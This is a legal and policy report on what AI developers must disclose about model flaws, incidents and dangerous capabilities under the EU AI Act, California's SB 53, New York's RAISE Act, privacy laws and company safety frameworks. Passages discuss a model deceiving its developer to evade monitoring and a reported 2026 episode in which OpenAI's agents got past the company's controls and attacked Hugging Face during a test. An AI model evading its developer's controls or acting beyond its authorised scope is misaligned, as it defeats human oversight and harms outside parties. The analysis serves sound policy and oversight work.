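Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated text of July 2026), the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare information for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, keep that information up to date and make it available to them. This duty applies before anyone is hurt. The Act calls companies that build on a model "providers of AI systems" and reserves "deployer" for organisations that use a finished system, which paragraph 1(b) does not cover.

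The information must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum it must contain. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of whether a newly found danger would change each item.

| What the developer must describe | Would a new danger change it? |
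|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Yes, if the developer no longer considers a use safe |
| Acceptable use policies | Only if the developer bans a use |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Only if the developer withdraws the model from a channel |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | Yes, if the danger comes from a connected tool |
| Versions of relevant software | Yes, if the fix needs a newer version |
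| Architecture and number of parameters | No |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Rarely |
| Licence | Only if the developer changes its terms |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use | Yes, if deployers should add a safeguard |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Only if the developer sets a new limit |
| Data for training, testing and validation, where applicable | Only if the danger comes from the data |

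No item on the list mentions risks, test results or newly discovered dangers. The developer's evaluation results belong in separate documents, which it gives to the authorities on request. But the list is only a minimum. If a developer learns that its model gives weapons advice, documents that describe the model as safe no longer give a good understanding of its limitations, so the developer probably has to correct them. It is much less clear that the developer has to alert anyone to the correction. "Make available" can mean putting a new document where companies may find it, and neither the article nor the annex sets a deadline. The developer can also invoke trade secrets.

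Developers can sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign agree to update their documentation when relevant facts change and to give the latest version to companies that build on the model. If such a company asks for further information that it needs, they must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. But a company that has never heard of a flaw has no reason to ask about it. Separate rules cover incidents that developers must report to regulators.

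### Hosted models, cloud platforms and open weights

The developer of a hosted model can protect every deployer with a single patch. Deployers may still need to check what their products told people before the patch. But they often cannot see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce the flaw after the fix, so the developer may be tempted to say nothing. A stricter safeguard can also break a legitimate product, such as a chemistry tutor that starts refusing half its pupils' questions.

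When a cloud company resells the model, it may be the only one with the deployers' contact details. The developer then has to send its warning through the cloud company, as Textron could have done through its dealer. The developer should also find out who controls each running copy, since a patch on its own computers may not change a copy on someone else's. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *FLARE-AI*) that before they can fix a reported flaw, they need to know which model and version the person used and how the person reached it. The paper gives the example of Claude, which people use through Anthropic's website, through an interface for programmers or inside products such as the code editor Cursor. A deployer needs the same details to tell whether a warning applies to its product.

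Warning is hardest when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, which does not know who has copies and cannot recall them. Some people will have altered the model and released it again under another name. Section 10 might require little of the developer because it cannot identify the people to warn, although a court could decide that a notice on the download site would reach enough of them to be worth posting. The AI Act exempts most developers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties, but not if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

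Since the developer cannot find the deployers, it needs to publish the warning where they can easily see it. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that developers publish statements listing which known vulnerabilities a model has and which it does not. A deployer's software could then check these statements regularly, if the deployer knows which model its version came from.

### Passing on a flaw that several models share

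Outside researchers find many flaws, and one flaw can affect several developers' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, argued for better disclosure by outsiders. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and others examined 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations in some way, but they found "little evidence" that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted every affected company to know had to report to each separately, and the forms varied in length, with 53 fields in one and seven in another.

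*FLARE-AI* proposes a system in which a researcher, user or other reporter fills in one form, with as few as six required answers. The software suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies, coordinating bodies and incident databases will receive it. The software itself stores nothing by default, though *FLARE-AI* acknowledges that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centres that would pass reports to subscribers. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report about its model Llama 3.3.

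Both plans focus on developers and public bodies. A clinic that uses a model in its booking system would still depend on the developer to pass the report on, unless the clinic itself subscribed. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread from a model into other companies' products, which they leave for future work. They also have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or quicker fixes.

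The timing rule comes from computer security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a roughly 30-year-old practice in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker first, and tells the public only after the maker has had enough time to fix it. The paper proposes extending this practice to any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, which requires the developer to state them clearly. Such practices can gain legal force without a statute because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts generally treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

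### A safeguard that fails after release

Suppose a developer hosts a model for 4,000 deployers. Nine weeks after the release, its testers find that a safeguard against helping people make poisons fails for a class of requests. The engineers expect to need ten days for a proper fix. On the first day the developer could send this notice:

> Since 3 March, version 4.2 of our model has sometimes given instructions for making poisons when it should have refused. Version 4.1 is not affected. If members of the public can type freely into your product, please switch to 4.1 or turn off free-text questions until we write again. Keep your logs from 3 March onwards. We expect to release a fix by 16 May and will update you every two days. Reply to this message if you cannot switch or if you find a harmful answer.

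A hospital whose booking service offers only menus can read this warning and take no action, while a chemistry tutoring company can switch to another version of the model that afternoon. Neither needs to know how the safeguard fails, so the developer should withhold the requests that defeat it, its test results for individual requests, and its explanation of the cause.

The number of recipients is a strong reason to withhold these details. If each of the 4,000 deployers independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.999^4,000, or about 98 per cent. If the developer gives the details only to five deployers that must test their own filters, the chance falls to about half of one per cent.

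A malicious reader can learn from even the short notice that a weakness exists. If there were no older version and deployers could do nothing useful for ten days, the developer should instead make the model refuse a much wider range of chemistry questions immediately, and tell deployers about that change without revealing the weakness that prompted it. The case for secrecy is weaker if attackers are already using the weakness or someone has published it, because deployers may then need the details to block requests themselves. Once the fix is in place, the developer should explain what went wrong in enough detail for deployers to search their logs.

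If a model's weights are open, the developer would have to post the notice publicly, so attackers would see it at the same time as deployers. The developer could release a corrected version, but people could keep running old copies that still had the flaw. It might therefore never be safe to publish the requests that exploit it.

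## What statutes require, permit and forbid

The main laws on AI incidents require developers to report to public authorities. They don't require developers to warn deployers or the people or companies harmed by an incident. They cover little of what developers learn from their own tests. Separate laws govern what developers may do with users' conversations.

### California's critical safety incidents

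California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these companies must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
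2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be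 murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere.

It is unclear how much harm the second category requires. A developer would probably argue that a catastrophic risk has materialised only once more than 50 people have been harmed or damage has exceeded $1 billion. The state could answer that the category covers any harm from such a risk, so a nerve agent made with a model's help would count even if it harmed only one person. The wording allows either reading, though the developer's seems more natural.

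Under the first category, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone dies or is injured as a result. Legislators chose this requirement. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including one that narrowed certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

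A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form is required to cover only the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

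A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when the developer learns that such an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. It must then tell the police, a public safety agency or another suitable authority. The duty doesn't cover other threats to life, such as a user's announcement that he will kill his neighbour, which fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident. Stolen weights or a loss of control qualify only if someone has already died or been injured, so in those cases the rule helps mainly when more people are at risk. Deception by a model is the only category that can clearly trigger the duty before anyone is harmed.

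Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. For example, a company that uses an unreleased model to write its software might assess whether the model could sabotage the code.

California's public records law does not cover incident reports or the internal-use summaries, so a deployer cannot use it to find out whether the model in its product has been involved in an incident. The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The public gets an annual report with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business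 and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), and it brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The four categories in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* match those in SB 53 almost word for word.

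The version Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if these gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even when the harm had not happened. Lawmakers had already agreed to amend that version when she signed it, according to the National Law Review.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the official text of the reporting rules, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Suppose an engineer finds logs on Monday that strongly suggest a model caused an injury, and the company's investigation confirms it three weeks later. In New York the report is due on Thursday of the first week. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident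 only when the investigation ended, and so had 15 days from then to report it.

Developers send their reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of internal-use risk every three months, and unlike in California they need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, and DIGIT's first annual report with anonymised information is due in 2028. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that every frontier developer must report incidents but only large ones must send the quarterly summaries, and that the law covers models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based.

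Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent safety audits, and mentions no separate deadline for incident reports.

California and New York both let a developer follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the state has approved the federal rule as at least equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports. There may be no such federal rule yet. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained in September 2026 that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

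In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

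The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than the American laws do. The definition includes death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. An incident must have caused one of these to be reportable, but it can qualify even if nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion.

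"Without undue delay" is vague, so the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the type of harm. Each deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

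The table shows who must receive a report and when. It includes two rules about users, discussed below. An asterisk marks a duty that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law or code | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
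| California SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York RAISE Act* | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | DIGIT | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act* | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
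| New York RAISE Act* | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | DIGIT | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT accepts |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same as Article 55 | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | Same as Article 55 | 5 days |
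| EU Code of Practice | Death | Same as Article 55 | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Same as Article 55 | 15 days |
| US federal law, section 2258A | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety (hosting services) | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly |

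New York has both a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates the difference between jurisdictions by contrasting a single 72-hour period in New York with the tiered deadlines of California and the EU code. However, the EU code is unusual in setting a shorter deadline for a disabled power grid than for a death, possibly because a grid failure can go on to hurt many people whom a quick response could still protect.

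### A dangerous capability without an event

Suppose that after a developer releases a model, its testers find that the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, but nobody has used it that way. The discovery may well reveal a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. But the risk has not materialised, nobody has stolen the weights, the developer has not lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived anyone, so neither California's incident rule nor New York's requires the developer to tell anybody.

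The California Legislature seems to have had the discovery of dangerous capabilities in mind when it passed SB 53. One of its findings is that prompt reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. However, the reporting duty that follows covers events rather than capabilities themselves.

Other parts of SB 53 fill some of the gap. If the testers had found the problem before launch, a large developer would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the launch date, though it could have redacted details to protect public safety or trade secrets. After a launch, the next such summary is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services don't cover the nerve agent either, because they concern risks from the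 company's internal use of its models, and this risk comes from public use.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that found its model gives meaningful help with chemical weapons, but kept telling customers it doesn't, would risk breaking this rule, though it could comply with the rule by saying nothing. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise in a framework to notify the government of such a finding would be legally binding. The law doesn't require frameworks to include that promise.

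The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report capabilities. When signatories of the code release a model, they must give the AI Office a report that describes the model's risks and explains why they consider those risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined that explanation, as the March discovery surely would. The update would go to the AI Office, which can demand changes to the model, but not automatically to deployers or the police.

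There are good reasons to tie reporting duties to events. A death or a break-in has a date, so investigators can later check whether the company reported it on time. Test results are more numerous and harder to interpret. A model may succeed at a laboratory-planning exercise in one run out of fifty, or give wrong instructions that only a chemist would catch. A duty to report every alarming result could make the few that matter hard to find. A file of unfixed dangers would also be a target for thieves. These are reasons to require reports only of serious, confirmed capabilities, and only to a small number of officials, but not to let a developer that is certain its released model can help kill thousands of people delay its report until somebody uses the model that way.

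### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. California considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the news site Mission Local. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told the site that the state should have adopted his stricter earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

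The state's view is easy to accept for three of the four categories. An intruder at Hugging Face might in principle reach the weights of other companies' models, but the theft category requires death or bodily injury, and nobody reported either. The loss-of-control category otherwise fits the attack quite well, but it has the same requirement. The attack also resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, which is one of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. On the more natural reading, though, it would have had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and it did far less harm than that.

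The deception category raises a harder question because it requires no injury. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but an agent can do that without deceiving anyone, by exploiting a software flaw. The state would have to show that the agents misled OpenAI, for instance by disguising their activity in the logs. OpenAI could reply that it all happened in a test, but the exemption covers only tests designed to bring out this type of deception, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of them. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agents' ability to break into a real company without instructions is at least some evidence of that.

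The attack probably fell outside the law. Only the deception category could arguably cover it, and that depends on what the agents did to OpenAI, not on what they did to Hugging Face. The law might therefore cover an agent that hid its work from its developer but hurt no outsider, yet exempt one that openly broke into ten hospitals.

OpenAI itself asked for an amendment to the law in August 2026. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to gather expert proposals within two months, including one to add loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition. The nonbinding recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they call for wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. SB 53 provides for an annual review of who counts as a frontier developer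 and what counts as a frontier model, but not of what counts as an incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and twelve others, gives advice on implementing California's SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety measures but gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The bargain is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The report warns that the state's early choices, including how it sorts and prioritises information about incidents, will shape its approach for years, and recommends that California ensure developers report enough about serious incidents.

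By the report's own standard, the law did badly on the Hugging Face attack. It was meant to produce evidence, but it did not require anyone to report one of the year's most informative events. A wider definition would fix that but would also bring in minor escapes and false alarms, so sorting the reports matters. The report's contributors come from several sides of the question. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

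### Child sexual abuse material

The firmest American duty to report users' conduct is in section 2258A, which requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered apparent sex trafficking of children and attempts to entice them into sexual activity. Services may report a crime of this type that appears to be planned or imminent, but they don't have to. They also decide much of what a report contains, including whether to give details that identify the user.

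Section 2258A does not require a service to monitor its users or search for child sexual abuse material. One reason is that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If a statute ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as the government's agents and exclude what they found from trials. A company that scans by choice mostly avoids this problem.

As a result, developers must report what they find but can choose whether to look. A developer that checks every uploaded image will make many reports, while one that checks none may lawfully make hardly any. The number of reports a company makes therefore depends as much on how thoroughly it checks as on how its users behave.

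No equivalent federal law covers threats of violence. New York comes closer with a law requiring operators of AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicide and self-harm. Operators must direct the user to crisis services, but the law does not require them to call the police.

### When a developer may disclose a user's messages

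Privacy laws determine whether a developer may warn someone. The main one in the United States is the Stored Communications Act. Its emergency exception permits but does not require a service to give the contents of a user's messages to a government body if the service believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

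An honest belief that turns out to be wrong can still count as "good faith", which gives a developer considerable protection. The exception for message contents allows disclosure only to government bodies, so it would not let a developer forward a man's threatening messages to the woman he has threatened. The developer may give private people other information about a customer, such as a name or an internet address. It is doubtful whether the Act applies to chatbots at all, as Judge Corley's December order in the Tumbler Ridge cases suggests. A message to a chatbot has no human recipient apart from the company that runs it.

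The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for every disclosure of personal data. Protecting someone's life can be a legal basis, and so can a company's "legitimate interests" if the user's rights do not outweigh them. The regulation's preamble lists reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities as an example of a legitimate interest. Even then, the company may disclose only what is necessary for the purpose. For example, it could send police a user's six messages about an attack but should leave out his two years of questions about his marriage. Health information has stricter protection, which matters because threats and signs of mental illness often appear in the same conversation.

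Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information giving rise to a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. As in section 2258A, the service has no general duty to monitor. A hosting service is one that stores information for its users at their request, such as a social network. A developer could argue that its chatbot isn't a hosting service because it answers questions and stores conversations only incidentally, but a prosecutor could point to the chat history that users save and return to. If such chatbots are hosting services, European law already requires many referrals that American law only allows.

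Canada's federal privacy law for companies lets a company disclose personal information without consent to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. Unlike under the American exception, the recipient can be the threatened person. The company must then inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. A separate provision lets a company approach the authorities if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to.

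After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada considered whether to turn this permission into a duty. Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission. It was still before Parliament on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement of how the bill might affect constitutional rights. Parliament can still amend the bill, so it is not yet clear whether the final Act will require reports to the police or only protocols for helping users in a crisis.

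The difference would matter constitutionally. The Department's statement lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages, and explains that a law must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A duty to hand private conversations to the police would have to pass that test. Requiring developers to show distressed users a helpline number would easily pass, but would not have alerted the police in Tumbler Ridge.

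### An attack on a hospital

A criminal gets the password to a dental supplier's account with a large AI developer. On Tuesday night he uses the developer's model to break into a hospital's network and disable it. The developer finds the conversation on Wednesday morning. Doctors are working from paper and ambulances are driving to other hospitals, but no patient has been harmed.

California law does not require the developer to report this attack. The criminal stole a password, not the model's weights. The model did what he asked and deceived no one, so there was no loss of control or deception by the model. The damage is far below $1 billion, and the definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a cyberattack directed by a human. Because there is no critical safety incident, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, even though a patient could die that afternoon. If a patient did die, the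 developer would probably still have no duty to report, since neither tampering with the weights nor a loss of control would have caused the death. If the model had attacked the hospital on its own initiative, the first injury would make the attack a critical safety incident, and the danger to other patients would trigger the 24-hour rule.

New York's definition leads to the same result after 1 January 2027, so its shorter deadline never starts. An Illinois law with similar terms would be no stricter.

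If the hospital is in the EU, its network is likely to count as critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers a disruption to that network only if it is both serious and irreversible, so it may not apply if technicians restore the network from backups by the weekend. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice should still treat the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it by Monday, or by Friday if the damage looks irreversible. The report would go to the AI Office, which can investigate the model.

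Section 2258A does not apply because there is no abuse material. The Stored Communications Act, if it applies, lets the developer send the attacker's messages to the police at once because patients are in danger of death. It might not let the developer send them to a private hospital, though a county hospital might count as a government body. The developer could still give a private hospital the attacker's IP address and ask the police to pass on the rest.

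European privacy law would allow the developer to send the police a report limited to the relevant conversation, and probably to warn the hospital directly. Article 18 would require the report to the police if the developer's service counts as hosting, because an attack that shuts down a hospital threatens lives. Canadian law would allow the developer to warn the hospital directly, because the hospital would need the information in an emergency, but the developer would then have to write to any person whose information it had disclosed. Bill C-34 would impose no duties unless Parliament had passed it and it had come into force.

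On Wednesday morning, the developer may call the police in all of these places and can give the hospital at least enough information to start defending itself. In California, none of these statutes would require it to call anyone.

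## What developers have promised governments and one another, and what they have shared

The statutes require few reports of dangerous capabilities, so governments and rival developers depend mostly on companies' promises to hear of them. Developers make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they test their most advanced models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

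### "Will", "may" and "aim to"

The table compares clauses about warning people outside the company. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025 and in the July 2026 version. The others come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a post by Google DeepMind (2025) and a draft framework that xAI published in February 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Recipient | Decisive words |
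|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A model needs more than the company's basic safeguards | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "will notify" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Policymakers | "will" |
| OpenAI | An incident that the law makes reportable | "appropriate authorities" | "will" |
| OpenAI | Any other incident | Not specified | if "advisable" |
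| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety | "appropriate government authorities" | "aim to share" |
| xAI | An imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Law enforcement | "would" |

Anthropic's 2025 promise was the clearest. It named a recipient and was triggered by a decision the company already had to make about which safeguards a model needed. Anthropic completely rewrote the document in February 2026, and that year's version does not contain the promise.

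The loss may be smaller than it looks. The old clause set no deadline and did not specify what the notice would contain, so a one-line email could have satisfied it. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed publicly. Anyone can check whether the reports appear. But Anthropic may remove details that someone could exploit to cause harm, and a security agency would probably need those details most.

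The promise in the second row commits Anthropic to identifying the most worrying ways of using such a model to make a weapon, drafting recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and giving this material to policymakers. Anthropic makes no similar promise about a model that is unusually good at hacking. If staff report a breach of the same policy, and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" but "may provide public notice", so public notice is optional.

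OpenAI's framework says what the company "will" do, but this adds almost nothing to its legal duties. After an incident, staff check whether a statute requires a report and, if so, prepare one by the statutory deadline. They also consider whether any other outreach is advisable. If a criminal used an OpenAI model to shut down a Californian hospital, as in the earlier example, the framework would leave the company as free to stay silent as California's statute does. Both clauses apply only after an incident. If tests show that an unreleased model is more dangerous than expected, the framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards or hold back the release, but not to alert anyone before launch.

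Google DeepMind assesses the risk itself, only aims to share what it finds, and will do so only where sharing helps "the development of safe AI". The most important limit is that the promise covers only "unmitigated" risks. If a model could guide a novice through making a virus, but the company believed its filters stopped nearly all such requests, it could regard the risk as mitigated and tell nobody. The government might then learn of the danger only after the filters failed. ConductAtlas still listed the clause in July 2026, after Google DeepMind revised the framework in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that revision, found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

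xAI's clause covers only imminent threats, so a test result alone would not trigger it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that xAI was the only developer to name the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but had not decided which scores would require a response. Meta's February 2025 framework dealt with the most dangerous models mainly through internal measures, such as stopping development and limiting access to a few experts.

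### Two audits of public documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion concerns sharing information with other developers and governments. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of them could have promised far more by adopting commitments that other companies had already made.

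An overall score is a poor guide to any single criterion, and Anthropic scored 34 per cent before it rewrote its policy. The study's observations about wording are more useful here. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

Vague promises are safer for a company under California's SB 53, as they are in a negligence suit. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may not apply to every published promise. OpenAI's document is its official framework under SB 53, but Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*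 might therefore harm only Anthropic's reputation.

The other audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. One was to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous or emerging capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

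Four of the indicators cover information sharing: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with government, whether it has set up or joined a forum for sharing, and whether that forum shares information about risks. Separating companies from government is sensible because a developer might tell a security agency about a new hacking technique but keep it from a competitor.

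The scores for information sharing are a poor guide to how many warnings companies gave, because they depend on published evidence. A developer that telephoned a security agency every month about hackers it had found, but published nothing about the calls, would score 0 for sharing with government. Another could score 1 by publishing documents about its partnership with the government, even if it had had nothing urgent to report for a year. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and that some may lack the authority to disclose what they shared with a government.

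The six highest scorers overall were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may have been more diligent than the others, but membership probably also helped them score on the indicators about forums. As a remedy, the audit proposes that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it. The report could, for instance, give the number of warnings and the type of recipient without revealing the content of any warning.

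### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A developer that wants to warn someone about a capability may not know whom to call. If its model is unusually good at designing toxins, health officials, chemical suppliers and other developers may all need to know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would put a clearing house between the developer and these recipients. "Dual-use" means useful for both attack and defence. The plan covers only the United States and would work in five steps:

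1. A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, obtains evidence that a model has a dual-use capability.
2. The finder sends the evidence to the "coordinator", an office that Congress would choose within the government. The law could require some reports and leave others voluntary.
3. The coordinator assesses the reports, using terms that developers and agencies have agreed in advance, and picks out the noteworthy ones.
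4. It passes them to "defenders", mainly working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency.
5. The defenders study the capability further and prepare a response.

Suppose a developer discovers in March that an unreleased model can take over a type of controller common in water plants, and reports this to the coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to the agency responsible for water. The agency repeats the test and asks the controller's manufacturer for a fix, while other developers check whether their models can do the same. If the developer plans to release the model in June, the plants have about three months to prepare.

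The plan resembles the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, described earlier. The comparison fits the water example because the model's skill depends on flaws in the controller, which the manufacturer can repair.

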